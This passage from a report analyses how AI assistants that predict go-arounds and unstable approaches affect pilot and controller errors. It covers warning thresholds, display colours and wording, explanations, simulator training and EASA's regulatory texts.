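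The controllers' judgement about cancelled take-offs is more convincing because it is based on experience. One described a recent take-off that the crew abandoned at about 90 knots, after which the brakes needed about 30 minutes to cool. All the controllers said they would normally let the departure continue and separate the two aircraft in the air.

SafeOPS chose a precision of 90% so that controllers could interpret a prediction as almost certain, but its guidelines would tell them that a prediction does not necessarily mean a go-around. The two are compatible, but the high precision also encourages the confidence that the guidelines warn against. Higher recall would create a similar problem when the tool gives no warning. At 80% recall, only about one in 1,750 arrivals without a warning would go around, so controllers would have better reason to rely on the absence of a warning and less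 practice at handling unexpected go-arounds. Abate and Humm recognise this risk and call for simulations with and without the tool to measure how controllers' behaviour changes.

### MITRE's estimate for a digital copilot

*Quantifying the Safety Benefits of a Digital Copilot in General Aviation*, an American study by Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues, extended the calculation to accident rates. It assessed a prototype app from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for people who fly light aircraft alone. The app reads out checklists, finds radio frequencies and warns of problems such as a wrong turn on the ground or a steadily increasing bank angle.

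The researchers built eight event trees, one for each phase of flight from taxiing out to taxiing in, and 30 fault trees. These contained 38 possible pilot errors and 12 outside conditions, such as bad weather. The researchers grouped the errors by whether the task relied on reasoning, rules or practised skill, and calculated a starting probability for each group from five years of accident data. Without the app, their model gave 767 accidents a year, compared with 734 in the records. The match is encouraging but is not an independent check, because the starting probabilities came from the same records.

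To estimate the app's effect, 26 pilots rated the workload of each task on a scale from 0 to 20, with and without it. The researchers then reduced the error probability according to the formula:

New probability = old probability × e^(−0.56 × reduction in workload)

The average reduction for the 19 tasks that the app affected was 2.2 points, which would cut an error probability by about 71%. The model predicted 40% fewer accidents and 66% fewer fatal ones if every pilot used the app. With the lower-quartile ratings the reductions were 10% and 25%, and with the upper-quartile ratings they were 49% and 77%. The pilots had read a description of the app but had not flown with it, so they rated the workload they expected. The researchers report that the predicted fall was statistically significant, but their test compared it only with the normal variation in accidents from year to year and did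 not account for uncertainty in the ratings or the formula.

The study's most useful result for a designer is that the largest reduction in error did not reduce risk the most. The app cut the probability of taking a wrong taxi route by 91%, but this error rarely leads to an accident. The app roughly halved the probability of losing control during the approach, which lowered the risk of an accident much more.

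The study has a serious gap, however, when applied to fallible predictions. Its fault trees include only human errors and outside conditions, so the app never gives a false alert or misses a problem. In the study's model, the app reduces the probability that a pilot fails to recognise an unworkable approach and go around to 39% of its original value. If the app detected only 53% of such approaches, like the SafeClouds.eu model, and made no difference to the rest, the probability would fall to 0.53 × 0.39 + 0.47, or 68% of the original. That is a reduction of 32% instead of 61%, before counting any harm from false alerts or from pilots who had come to rely on the app.

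### Simulating rare losses of separation

The most important event in the tower, two aircraft coming too close, is rare even among go-arounds. An analyst could estimate how often it would happen by simulating random combinations of speed, spacing and timing, but an event with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only about 100 times in a million runs. *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) uses a more efficient method.

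Subset simulation reaches a rare outcome through a series of more common ones. For example, the analyst might find the closest tenth of simulated encounters, generate new cases similar to those, and find the closest tenth again. After four steps, the remaining cases represent 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The method needs far fewer runs because most of them simulate conditions that lead to trouble.

The researchers used a simulation to test a new procedure that controllers had worked out in earlier simulator exercises. They found that when the model predicts a go-around, the procedure could keep the aircraft farther apart than current practice does and so avoid breaching the required separation, which at Munich is three nautical miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically. The simulation is better evidence for the procedure than the exercises alone because it covers many more traffic situations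 than controllers had time to try.

The result applies only when the model has predicted the go-around. The researchers also planned for software to carry out the procedure in place of a controller, which would leave out late, forgotten and rejected responses. In the earlier exercises, Beller and colleagues had assumed that a go-around the model missed is no different from one without the tool, so the comparison excluded any effect of complacency. If the procedure halved the risk of an infringement whenever a controller followed it, and controllers followed it in 15% of go-arounds, the risk across all go-arounds would fall by 7.5%. False warnings and complacency would reduce that gain.

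## Reducing errors through the display and its explanations

A display cannot show events that the model fails to predict, but a good one makes people less likely to overlook, misread or wrongly dismiss its warnings, and less likely to mistake a blank screen for a favourable forecast. The designers of both European assistants asked future users about this before they had a working system to test.

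Humm and Abate interviewed nine controllers in the SafeOPS workshops, for four hours each. The controllers described how they currently handle a go-around, watched animations of real traffic on an imitation radar screen, and then went through their tasks again as if they had the prediction tool. In the animations, an arriving aircraft's marker changed colour when the tool predicted a go-around. The researchers had 23 questions about the display, such as whether it caught the controller's attention and whether the controller wanted to know the reason for the prediction. The interviews were open conversations and not everyone answered every question, so a count such as "four of nine" does not mean the other five disagreed.

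SafeTeam held six workshops with pilots, airline staff and project members in April and May 2023, and also used a questionnaire. None of the participants in either project's workshops had worked with live predictions, so their answers show what users want and how they imagine using it, but are weaker evidence of what would prevent errors.

### Dismissed warnings and the threshold

People dismiss warnings when too many are false. The main remedy is to raise the probability threshold above which the display shows a warning, which reduces false warnings but increases missed events. Seven of the nine controllers said their use of the tool would depend on its reliability, and that they would want to switch it off if it was inaccurate. Six preferred to see only a warning above a set probability, typically 90% or higher. Humm and Abate therefore recommended displaying only very likely go-arounds,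 even if the tool missed many others.

The task analysis gives another reason for a high threshold. The researchers asked what controllers would do if the tool gave a probability close to 100%, and if it gave one of 50% or less. In both cases, controllers would generally hold the departure because safety takes priority over capacity. A weak prediction would therefore cause about as much delay as a strong one but be right much less often. In good visibility, if both aircraft were in the same wake category, controllers might instead release the departure and watch the arrival closely, especially if the probability was low.

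Early versions of the model had a precision of about 90% at both airports studied, but they caught only 43% of go-arounds at one and 21% at the other. In 10,000 approaches with 35 go-arounds, the model would miss about 20 at the first airport and about 28 at the second. The controllers accepted this because an unpredicted go-around would surprise them no more than it does today. Some of the misses were unrelated to the threshold, because the model used only aircraft tracking data and weather reports and so could not predict a go-around ordered by the controller.

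The right threshold for a warning depends on the benefit of a correct warning, *B*, and the harm from a false one, *H*. If the probability of the event is *p*, a warning is worth giving when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). A threshold of 90% is therefore right only if a false warning does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is hard to reconcile with the controllers' view that a false warning is "not a real problem", since it only delays a departure. The threshold makes more sense if most of the harm comes later, when a controller who has seen several false warnings ignores a correct one.

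The case for a high threshold is weaker in the cockpit because a pilot can check a speed warning against the instruments in a second or two, whereas a controller has little to check a prediction against. If a false warning did only as much harm as a correct one did good, the formula would put the threshold at 50%. SafeTeam suggested an adjustable threshold, and also that optimising the "area under curve" could settle the disagreement between airlines and pilots over misses and false warnings. Optimising that measure cannot settle it alone, because the measure covers all thresholds and does not favour any one of them, so someone still has to decide how many false warnings are acceptable to prevent one unstable approach.

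### Late responses and the time of the warning

All nine controllers wanted the prediction as early as possible. They first check an arriving aircraft's label when the crew makes contact, which happens 8 to 10 miles from the runway at the earliest. The animations showed the warning at 4 miles, about 107 seconds from the runway at 135 knots. The controllers agreed that this was close to the limit for changing a plan. Humm and Abate still recommended giving up warning time to gain accuracy.

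A designer could avoid choosing one distance by showing the warning whenever the probability crosses the threshold, but the probability may cross it several times. Some controllers wanted a warning to stay unchanged once it appeared, while others wanted the display to change as soon as the prediction did. Humm and Abate advised against warnings that come and go without notice, because each change distracts the controller and, unlike a falling speed or altitude, shows no trend.

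Engineers often handle this kind of flicker with two thresholds. The warning might appear at 90% and clear only below 60%. If successive predictions were 91%, 88%, 92% and 87%, a single threshold at 90% would turn the warning on and off twice, but two thresholds would keep it on. The drawback is that a warning could remain at 65%, even though the controller has learned to read it as nearly certain.

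In the cockpit, SafeTeam's participants wanted predictions to start at the beginning of the final approach. One group asked for 30 to 60 seconds' notice. Another participant thought 30 seconds was enough because the engines need about 7 seconds to go from idle to go-around power. That would give the crew time to abandon the approach, but correcting a problem can take longer. Selecting a forgotten flap setting takes a few seconds, while losing 20 knots on a descending path may take the full 30 seconds. An assistant could reasonably warn about excess speed earlier than about a missing flap setting, even though this would produce more false warnings.

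### Overlooked warnings: position, colour and sound

Controllers have no time to check another screen, so Humm and Abate recommended putting the complete warning on the radar display, beside the aircraft it concerns. All nine controllers were satisfied with a change in the colour of the aircraft's marker and call sign, but they disagreed about which colour to use.

| Colour | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
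| Orange | Matches the colours of the conflict alert | Close to the yellow of a normal arrival, so a busy controller might overlook it, and some shades look red in certain light |
| Magenta | Clearly different from yellow | Possibly too distracting, and the electronic flight strips already use it for an aircraft's first contact |
| Red | The electronic strips mark a go-around with a red frame | Normally means an emergency, so it suits a go-around that has begun better than a predicted one |

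The most consistent choice is orange for a predicted go-around and red for an actual one. Humm and Abate also advised against relying on colour alone and recommended a further cue, such as the letters "GA". Some controllers wanted any added text on its own line so that nobody would read it as part of the call sign. The whole display should use no more than six colours with distinct meanings, because people have trouble telling more than that apart.

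It is harder to decide how prominent the warning should be. Humm and Abate rank a predicted go-around below a conflict alert, so they would let more important information cover the warning. They also accept that a controller might notice it only when looking directly at that aircraft. But they cite research in which controllers under heavy workload missed even the conflict alert, which blinks red. The go-around warning, a steady orange label, would presumably be easier to miss.

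CARA's error probabilities support adding a sound, but none of the 23 questions covered one. Based on the early models' results, a controller handling 20,000 arrivals a year would hear the sound only about 33 times at the first airport and 16 times at the second. The usual objection, that control rooms and cockpits already have too many noises, is therefore weak for the tower tool.

With an audible warning, pilots would hear a sound on a larger share of approaches. One group in the SafeTeam workshops wanted no sound, because spoken alerts already compete for attention during an approach. Others wanted a short tone followed by two or three words, with little repetition. Nearly everyone disliked vibration. SafeTeam chose to show the visual warning on the primary flight display, which shows speed, altitude and attitude, because the pilot flying already looks there most. One participant asked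 whether only the pilot monitoring should see the warning, but another pointed out that the crew would then miss it if that pilot became incapacitated.

### Misread warnings: wording and percentages

The animations showed the probability as a percentage next to the call sign. Two controllers said they understood it and two found it hard to interpret. Four thought someone might read the number as part of the call sign. Humm and Abate describe two common distortions in how people read probabilities. Some readers pull every value towards 50%, so that 90% feels more like 75%, and others exaggerate, so that 70% feels almost certain. Other people ignore the number. Humm and Abate concluded that the display should leave out the percentage.

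One controller disagreed and wanted to see whether a go-around was becoming more or less likely. That trend could be useful when the aircraft is ten miles out, but at four miles the controller would have little time to follow it.

Removing the percentage prevents one misunderstanding but makes another more likely, because an orange "GA" does not show that one in ten aircraft with that label will land. The controllers also noticed that the prototype did not distinguish a predicted go-around from one in progress. Using a different symbol for each would help, perhaps "GA?" for the prediction. An advantage of a fixed threshold over a changing number is that the label always means the same thing, so controllers can learn its meaning before they start work.

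For pilots, SafeTeam recommended showing a short message on the primary flight display and changing how the value at fault appears, such as by highlighting the airspeed or reversing its colours. Participants gave "Unstable - Airspeed Low" as an example of a spoken message. This wording identifies the value and whether it is too high or too low, so a crew is less likely to correct the wrong thing.

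The participants wanted the same kind of phrase for an expected problem and a current one, but "unstable" is a poor choice for a prediction. The landing monitor on some aircraft already uses the word below 450 feet, when the crew should go around at once. A crew that heard it at four miles might go around when it only needed to slow down, or might come to take the later announcement less seriously. "Check speed" would be a better candidate.

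The participants also disagreed about how urgent the message should look. Aircraft displays distinguish advisories, cautions and warnings, in rising order of urgency. One workshop proposed an advisory before the gate and a caution after it, and another wanted the level to depend on the probability and the distance to the runway. For most predictions, a caution seems the best compromise. A crew setting the final flap could easily overlook an advisory, and a red warning would look the same as one for an approach that is already unstable.

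### Wrong corrections and recommended actions

A display could also recommend what to do. Eight of the nine controllers wanted no recommendations or feedback on the screen because they would be distracting, and all nine agreed that the tool should never act by itself. Some pilots wanted to know by what point they had to lower the landing gear or use the speed brakes to be stable at the gate, but others feared that crews would lose their flying skills if they relied on the assistant to work this out.

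Workshop participants also objected that advice to slow down and extend the flaps is useless if the controller has told the crew to keep a certain speed. Lowering the gear early is more often possible, since it adds drag and helps the aircraft descend without gaining speed.

A more basic problem is that the prediction model learns which conditions tend to come before an unstable approach, not what would happen if the crew acted. Crews lower the gear early when they are already too high or too fast, so recorded flights with early gear extension may have been unstable more often than others. A model trained on those flights could associate early gear extension with instability and recommend against it when the crew needs it.

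Pilots also asked for the assistant to indicate whether they could still stabilise the approach by the gate. Answering this requires a performance calculation based on the aircraft's weight, speed, height and drag, and on the wind. A designer could use the model to warn of a problem and the calculation to show whether lowering the gear now would solve it. Without that calculation, the display should show which value is at fault and leave the correction to the crew.

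### A blank display that looks like good news

Humm and Abate found a cautionary example in an older system that alerts controllers when an aircraft is about to enter restricted airspace. The protected areas appeared on the screen when they became active and disappeared when they became inactive, without notice. If the controller had a certain map open, the map covered the area completely, and nothing showed whether the protection was on.

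SafeTeam's design has a similar gap. Its participants wanted the aircraft's central message screen to show when the assistant had failed or a pilot had overridden it. But an assistant that is inactive because the approach is outside the conditions it can handle has not failed, so the design does not clearly require a message, although pilots in the first workshop asked for an indication of whether the assistant was active.

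The display could show a label only when there is no prediction, which would keep it uncluttered on most flights, but a display fault could also hide the label. Alternatively, a small label could stay on while the model is working, so that any failure makes it disappear. Pilots might come to read this label as approval of the approach, particularly if it was green. Its wording should therefore describe the assistant, for example "prediction on", and its colour should be neutral. The tower needs the same label if controllers can switch the tool off, because the next person at the position has to know whether it is on.

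Pilots also disagreed about whether the assistant should announce that an approach had become stable again. An all-clear would reassure a crew that had responded well, but it would also be another prediction, and a wrong one could lead the crew to stop correcting too early.

### Three kinds of transparency

The words "transparent" and "explainable" cover three kinds of information about a model, which people need at different times: the reason for a particular warning, the model's general limits, and a record of what it did.

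The reason for a prediction is the only explanation that pilots and controllers have to read during the approach, when other tasks also need their attention. *Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, 2026) defines the aim as letting pilots understand how the AI reached a result while they perform their tasks on the flight deck. In the SafeOPS workshops, two of the nine controllers thought the cause of the predicted go-around was the only important information missing from the display, but four said it would take too long to process. All nine agreed that context such as the weather or the stability of the approach would be useful, but seven wanted to see it only on request.

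These answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because a reason is worth reading only if it could change what the controller does. If an aircraft is ten miles out in light traffic and the reason is wind, the controller can also plan for the next few arrivals, which the same wind may affect, whereas an unusually high speed concerns only that aircraft. If the aircraft is four miles out and a departure is waiting, the controller would hold the departure whatever the cause, so reading the reason would only take up time. Once the go-around has begun, the cause no longer matters to the tower.

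A displayed reason can also be misleading. The weather reports used by SafeOPS came out only every 20 minutes, so "wind" might refer to a gust that had passed. The inputs that influence a model most are also not always useful to a pilot. The strongest input to the SafeClouds.eu model, for example, was the airport's air-pressure setting, which no crew could correct. In one SafeTeam workshop, participants suggested separating factors that the pilot can influence from external ones. This would be more useful than a ranking of inputs, but the display would no longer fully explain how the model reached its result.

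The model's general limits include how often its warnings are right, which airports and approaches it covers, and which events it cannot predict. For example, a controller who knows that the SafeOPS model cannot predict go-arounds ordered by the tower can better interpret the absence of a warning. These limits don't change from minute to minute, so controllers and pilots can learn them before a shift or flight. Seven of the nine controllers wanted an official document that defined the displayed states and the system's limitations.

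SafeTeam left most of the remaining detail until after landing. Its participants wanted the assistant to store the predicted probabilities, the contributing factors, the algorithm used and its uncertainty, and any alerts shown or suppressed. The record would also include the pilots' actions, such as muting an alert or changing the flaps. Many pilots did not want to see several of these items in flight, but on the ground a crew has time to compare the prediction with what happened.

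The European project HARVIS reached a similar conclusion after testing AI assistants for diversions and go-arounds with pilots in a simulator. According to Humm and Abate, the pilots were interested but had little trust in the AI, and the project proposed addressing this with training and with post-flight analysis of the AI's reasons.

The record shows the alert and the pilots' actions on the same timeline, so it could also help analysts identify warnings that look false only because the crew corrected the approach. Analysts could then exclude these cases from the count of false warnings, although it remains uncertain whether the approach would have become unstable without the correction.

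### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation may make people more willing to follow a warning without helping them judge whether it is right. Suppose pilots using three versions of the display receive 20 correct warnings and 10 false ones in a simulator. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

| Display | Correct warnings accepted | False warnings accepted | Share of warnings accepted | Share of decisions that were right |
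|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 14 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 67% | 60% |
| Persuasive reason | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 63% |
| Informative reason | 18 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 70% | 83% |

The informative reason helped pilots reject most of the false warnings but hardly changed overall acceptance. The persuasive reason barely improved the pilots' decisions, yet it would look better in a study that measured only acceptance.

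Humm and Abate report that people trust a model when its visible reasoning matches their own idea of how a decision should be made. This suggests why persuasion is a real risk. A crew that already feels it is flying fast will readily believe a message about speed, even a false one. The crew may doubt a correct warning that gives an unexpected reason, although that warning would add the most to what they already know.

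In one of the largest recent studies of pilots in this area, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested the Airborne Digital Assistant of the European research project JARVIS with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator from 29 September to 30 October 2025. The assistant, from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, helped with controllers' instructions during taxi and take-off, decisions during the cruise, and preparations for arrival and landing. One research question was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently.

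Each pilot flew three scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, measured their workload and situational awareness, and asked about trust afterwards. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives the same account and adds that the analysis was still under way. The full results do not appear to be public yet.

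Comparing flights with and without an assistant measures the effect of the whole system, so it may not show how the information given to pilots affects their decisions. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers would have to give pilots the same recommendations with different amounts of explanation, and neither account mentions such a comparison. The recorded decisions are still valuable because they could show whether pilots chose better, as well as whether they liked the assistant. In an earlier simulator study, DLR (2025) tested a teaming display with 19 commercial pilots and reported that it could provide valuable support, but that study concerned how a pilot and an assistant share tasks.

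DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) presents the findings of LOKI, a four-year project that included an assistant for choosing alternative routes and airports. The researchers concluded that trust depends on the AI's performance, clear information about its capabilities and limits, training, and gradual introduction. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots wanted enough context to understand why the system made a recommendation and to check it against their own experience.

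These findings support explaining a model's limits, but they are about trust, and a crew choosing an alternate airport often has minutes to think. In LOKI's most striking performance result, controllers working with a digital controller handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum. This increase came from sharing the work, so it is not evidence that explanations improved anyone's judgement.

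MAHALO, another European project, planned a comparison closer to what is needed. Its researchers built one AI that proposed the most efficient solutions to conflicts between aircraft, with different levels of explanation, and another that imitated how controllers solve them. The comparison could show whether controllers accept a better but unfamiliar solution once they know the reason for it, or prefer solutions that resemble their own. Humm and Abate wrote before the results were available.

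Explanations can do little to improve decisions with the tower tool, because nine in ten of its warnings are meant to be correct. A controller who accepted all of 100 warnings would be right 90 times. If explanations led the controller to reject five of the ten false warnings but also five of the 90 correct ones, the controller would still be right 90 times. The outcome would be worse, though, because ignoring a correct warning is more dangerous than delaying a departure over a false one. This supports the controllers who said that a reliable prediction was enough without an explanation.

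Explanations could help more where cockpit predictions have lower precision, and Beller and colleagues have already put SafeTeam's assistant into a simulator where researchers could measure this benefit. A suitable experiment would give pilots the same correct and false cautions with no reason, with the value at fault, or with a plausible but wrong value. If pilots corrected the wrong value as readily as the right one, wrong explanations would be causing pilot errors.

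## Training, procedures and regulatory approval

Pilots and controllers can still make errors when a display is well designed. An airline or tower can require an action in a written procedure if it is right every time, but pilots and controllers have to practise the judgement needed when the right action depends on the situation. The procedures and simulator lesson described here are proposals based on the pilot and controller error tables, and an operator would have to fit them to its existing rules.

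### Who calls the warning and who decides

In the cockpit, the pilot monitoring should call the warning, because the pilot flying is busy with the controls. The call should name the parameter and give its current reading, such as "check speed, one six five", so that nobody corrects the wrong thing. The pilot flying compares the speed with the distance left, decides on a correction and announces it. If the pilot monitoring stays silent, the pilot flying makes the call. Either pilot can order a go-around, and the other does not argue.

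Pilots can respond to a warning by following the rule assumed for the pilot error table, in which they check speed, flight path and configuration, correct anything that needs it, and apply the gate limits as usual. A warning alone does not require a go-around, because the aircraft has not yet reached the gate and may still be stable when it gets there.

A warning will sometimes seem to conflict with the instruments. If the message is "check speed" and the airspeed is already on target, the crew should go by the airspeed indicator, because slowing further could make the aircraft too slow. If the speed is high but falling, the warning and the instruments may both be right. An aircraft that is 20 knots fast and losing half a knot per second will still be 5 knots fast after 30 seconds, and the crew has to judge whether that is acceptable. A warning that agrees with a doubtful airspeed reading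 doesn't confirm it, since the model may be using the same faulty measurement.

The crew should make the usual callouts and gate check even when the assistant gives no warning. At the start of the approach, they also confirm that the assistant is on.

The runway controller decides how to respond to a warning, but any colleague in the tower who notices it first should point it out. The controller holds the departure unless the two aircraft would stay safely apart after a go-around, and marks the held flight until the arrival has landed or climbed away. The controller should not dismiss the warning even if the arrival looks normal on radar, because the crew may go around for a reason the radar doesn't show. The controller should not mention the prediction to the arriving crew, because this could influence their decision.

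| Remaining error | Written procedure | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Crew dismisses a correct warning because the speed is already falling | Check the speed and distance before dismissing any warning | Judge whether the aircraft will slow down enough by the gate |
| Crew notices the warning late, while setting the final flap | Go around if the approach is outside the limits at the gate | Recognise when too little distance remains for a correction |
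| Crew corrects the wrong value | Read out the value and its current reading | Match each message to the right instrument |
| Crew acts on a false warning | Make no correction that the instruments do not support | Check, then continue a normal approach without disturbing it |
| Crew or controller relies on silence | Make the usual callouts and keep a plan for a go-around | Notice a deviation when there is no warning |
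| Controller treats a prediction as certain | Never give the arrival's runway to another aircraft because of a prediction | Plan for both a landing and a go-around |
| Controller forgets to hold the departure | Mark the held flight | Resume the plan after an interruption |

An instructor must be able to observe whether a trainee has met a training objective. For example, "checks all three values before dismissing a warning" can be marked as done or not done, but "understands the assistant's limits" is too vague to mark this way.

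Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*, describe how Turkish Airlines fits such behaviours into the competencies it already assesses. For example, clearly stating disagreement with an AI output comes under communication. But they found no industry-wide definitions of these behaviours, so two airlines could assess the same crew differently. Their interviews also suggest that people from cultures with strong deference to authority may accept AI recommendations uncritically, and that unclear accountability can discourage people from challenging them. The case study is qualitative, two of its three authors work for the airline, and most of its examples come from offices on the ground. It supports writing down who may disagree with an AI and how, but does not show that the training reduces errors.

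### A simulator lesson

A crew should fly one approach with a correct warning, one with a false warning and one with an event the model misses. The instructor adds two routine approaches and varies the order so that the crew doesn't expect a problem every time. If each approach starts ten miles out, all five take about 20 minutes of flying.

| Approach | Set-up | Correct response | What the instructor records |
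|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | The tower asks for 170 knots until five miles, there is a tailwind, and "check speed" appears at four miles | Call the warning, add drag, and go around if still too fast at the gate | Time from message to correction, and the decision at the gate |
| False warning | Speed, path and configuration are normal, but "check speed" appears | Check all three, say that they are normal, and continue | Any unnecessary change of power or flap |
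| Missed event | A late descent leaves the aircraft above the glide path, and the assistant is on but gives no warning | Call the deviation, correct it, and go around if outside the limits at the gate | Time from deviation to callout |

The instructor should set the tailwind so that only a prompt correction works. A crew that corrects too late then has to practise the go-around that most crews avoid in service.

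Sarikaya and colleagues likewise recommend scenarios in which the AI's output is ambiguous, conflicts with other information or has degraded. However, the mix of cases in a lesson can teach crews to trust the AI too much or too little. In this lesson, half of the warnings are false and one in three approaches without a warning is unstable. With the SafeClouds.eu model in service, 15% of warnings would be false and 2.4% of approaches without a warning would be unstable. The instructor should give the crew the in-service figures in the debriefing.

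Controllers could practise the same three cases with a departure waiting. After a correct warning that the arrival will go around, the instructor interrupts with a radio call to see whether the controller still holds the departure. After a false warning, the arrival lands, so the runway must be free. In the third case, the system gives no warning, and the arrival goes around just after the departure has taken off.

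### Why training cannot repair a poor threshold

The illustrative HEART calculation gave a probability of 0.114 that a crew would fail to act on a correct warning. If the crew also had little experience with the assistant, and the unfamiliarity condition applied with a proportion of 0.1, its factor would be (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6, raising the probability to 0.296. Training that removed the unfamiliarity completely would reduce the number of correct warnings without a response from about 78 to 30 in 10,000 approaches. The model would still give no warning for 235 unstable approaches because its predicted probability would be below the threshold, though training can help crews notice these for themselves.

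A threshold that is too low produces too many false warnings. At a 4% base rate, Wang's six-mile model would give a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year about 60 warnings, of which only 8 would be correct. One or two simulator lessons a year are unlikely to outweigh more than 50 false warnings on real flights. Telling crews to take every warning seriously would also divert their attention to false ones during the busiest part of the approach.

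*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European research project HAIKU, makes the general point that training people to operate a poorly designed system is a poor strategy. An airline should therefore set the warning threshold before it designs the training. If it changes the threshold later, it must retrain crews, because a warning, or the lack of one, will mean something different.

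### Keeping the skill of judging an approach unaided

Controllers who tried HAIKU's tower assistant said they would probably use it mainly when busy, partly to avoid losing their own skills. Pilots can't as easily choose when to use a warning system, because it is useful for catching problems they haven't noticed. To help pilots keep their skills, an airline could instead hide the system's messages during some simulator sessions while the model kept running.

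A simple exercise would also help on the other approaches. At five miles, before any warning can appear, the pilot flying says whether the aircraft will be stable at the gate and what still has to change. The instructor later compares this forecast with the model's prediction and the actual outcome. If pilots' forecasts became less accurate from year to year, the airline would have evidence that they were losing the skill. Controllers could do a similar exercise with the tool off, explaining how they would separate the next arrival from the departure if the arrival went around.

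### The regulators' review of SafeTeam

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) presents early assessments by two aviation authorities. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, whose international arm was a partner in the project, assessed the cockpit assistant and an assistant for en-route controllers. Spain's aviation safety agency, AESA, led the assessment of a third assistant, for drone operators.

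The UK reviewers discussed the cockpit assistant with its developers in Munich and saw it in a simulator. They considered it promising but still in a "discovery phase". Its model covered only the Airbus A320 family and used data from a limited number of airlines and airports. Most airports use a similar three-degree glide slope, which helps, but approach speeds vary with weight, weather and airport elevation. The data did not fully cover this variation. The reviewers wanted tests at more types of airport and in more kinds of weather.

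The reviewers also questioned whether crews needed the assistant. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it, so a prediction would be nice to have but would not change their first decisions. The reviewers thought the display was less useful because it gave no advice on speed brakes, landing gear or flaps.

The pilots' claim is compatible with the flight records, because a crew can recognise an unstable approach and still decide to land. But recognising that an approach is already unstable is easier than predicting it at four miles. The reviewers recommended comparing pilots' own assessments with the model's predictions, which would show how much the assistant adds. For example, if crews would have noticed 200 of the 265 unstable approaches that the SafeClouds.eu model correctly predicts, the warnings would alert them to only 65 more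 in 10,000 approaches. If crews would have noticed only 50 unaided, the warnings would alert them to 215 more.

The en-route assistant forecasts how complex the traffic will be, so that controllers can plan ahead. The UK reviewers found that it had no way of detecting *model drift*, a loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from those in the training data. This loss could go unnoticed, especially in complex airspace. The system also displayed no confidence intervals or other measure of uncertainty, so controllers could not tell which forecasts were doubtful. No one had clearly defined how the developer, the air navigation service and the controller would share responsibility if a forecast contributed to an incident.

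The review concludes that it would be "premature" to set a regulatory position and that specialists should carry out a formal review closer to live trials. The assessment took place during development and the simulator exercises, and the developers had already adopted some of the recommendations, so the final versions may be better than those the reviewers saw.

### What EASA asks for and which texts bind

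The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI in aviation into levels by how much the system does. Both approach assistants appear to belong to Level 1, which covers systems that support a person's work but do not decide or act themselves. An EASA paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities sets out what regulators should ask about such systems (EASA, 2026).

EASA's questions on human oversight concern responsibility, training, alerts, overriding the system and recovering from its failures. The agency asks whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and states that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. An applicant seeking approval for the cockpit assistant would therefore have to show that two pilots can assess a warning in half a minute while configuring the aircraft.

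For explainability, EASA wants users, organisations and authorities to have enough information about the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of detail should suit the situation, so a short message in flight and a fuller record on the ground could be acceptable. EASA also asks what the system should not be used for. For the tower tool, one such use would be giving the runway to another aircraft because the model predicts a go-around.

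These questions are guidance. The status of the main European texts differs:

| Text | Status | Effect on an approach assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding law that applies in stages | Reaches aviation mainly through changes to aviation rules |
| Aviation Basic Regulation | Binding law | Provides the legal basis for approving aircraft and air traffic equipment |
| Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic services | Binding law | Makes the service provider responsible for the safety of a new tower tool |
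| Certification Specification 25.1302 on cockpit equipment | Technical standard that becomes a requirement through an aircraft's certification | Covers whether the crew can use the display safely |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposal | None yet, but shows what EASA may later expect |
| AI Concept Paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Guidance | Helps an applicant prepare evidence |
| AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Draft guidance | Extends the guidance to advanced automation and more AI techniques |

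EASA published the proposed amendment on 10 November 2025. Its detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Even after adoption, such specifications normally describe an accepted way to comply with the law and are not laws themselves.

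The draft concept paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA can make technical guidance binding for a particular aircraft by including it in a special condition, a requirement for features that existing standards do not cover. Whether guidance is binding therefore also depends on what the agency and the applicant settle during certification.

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the Basic Regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Most high-risk provisions were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, according to a 2025 document from the Council of the EU. The Council then approved a simplified version of the rules in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028 (National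 Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). EASA's own rulemaking is likely to matter more for these assistants than either date.

EASA's AI rulemaking may eventually change training law as well. Its terms of reference list the regulations on aircrew and on controller licensing among those affected. Until then, each airline has to decide for itself how to show that its crews can use predictions that may be wrong.

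### Using the HAIKU requirements to find gaps

HAIKU's list contains 165 questions in eight areas, from the design process to an organisation's readiness. EASA's guidance also includes 51 of them. Project teams applied the list to three prototypes and found it useful. Applying it to an assistant that helps a startled pilot recover identified 27 issues for further design work or testing. The teams could not yet answer many of the questions on training and organisational readiness because the prototypes were too early in development. The list has therefore had the least practical testing in these two areas, which an airline needs to address when it introduces an assistant.

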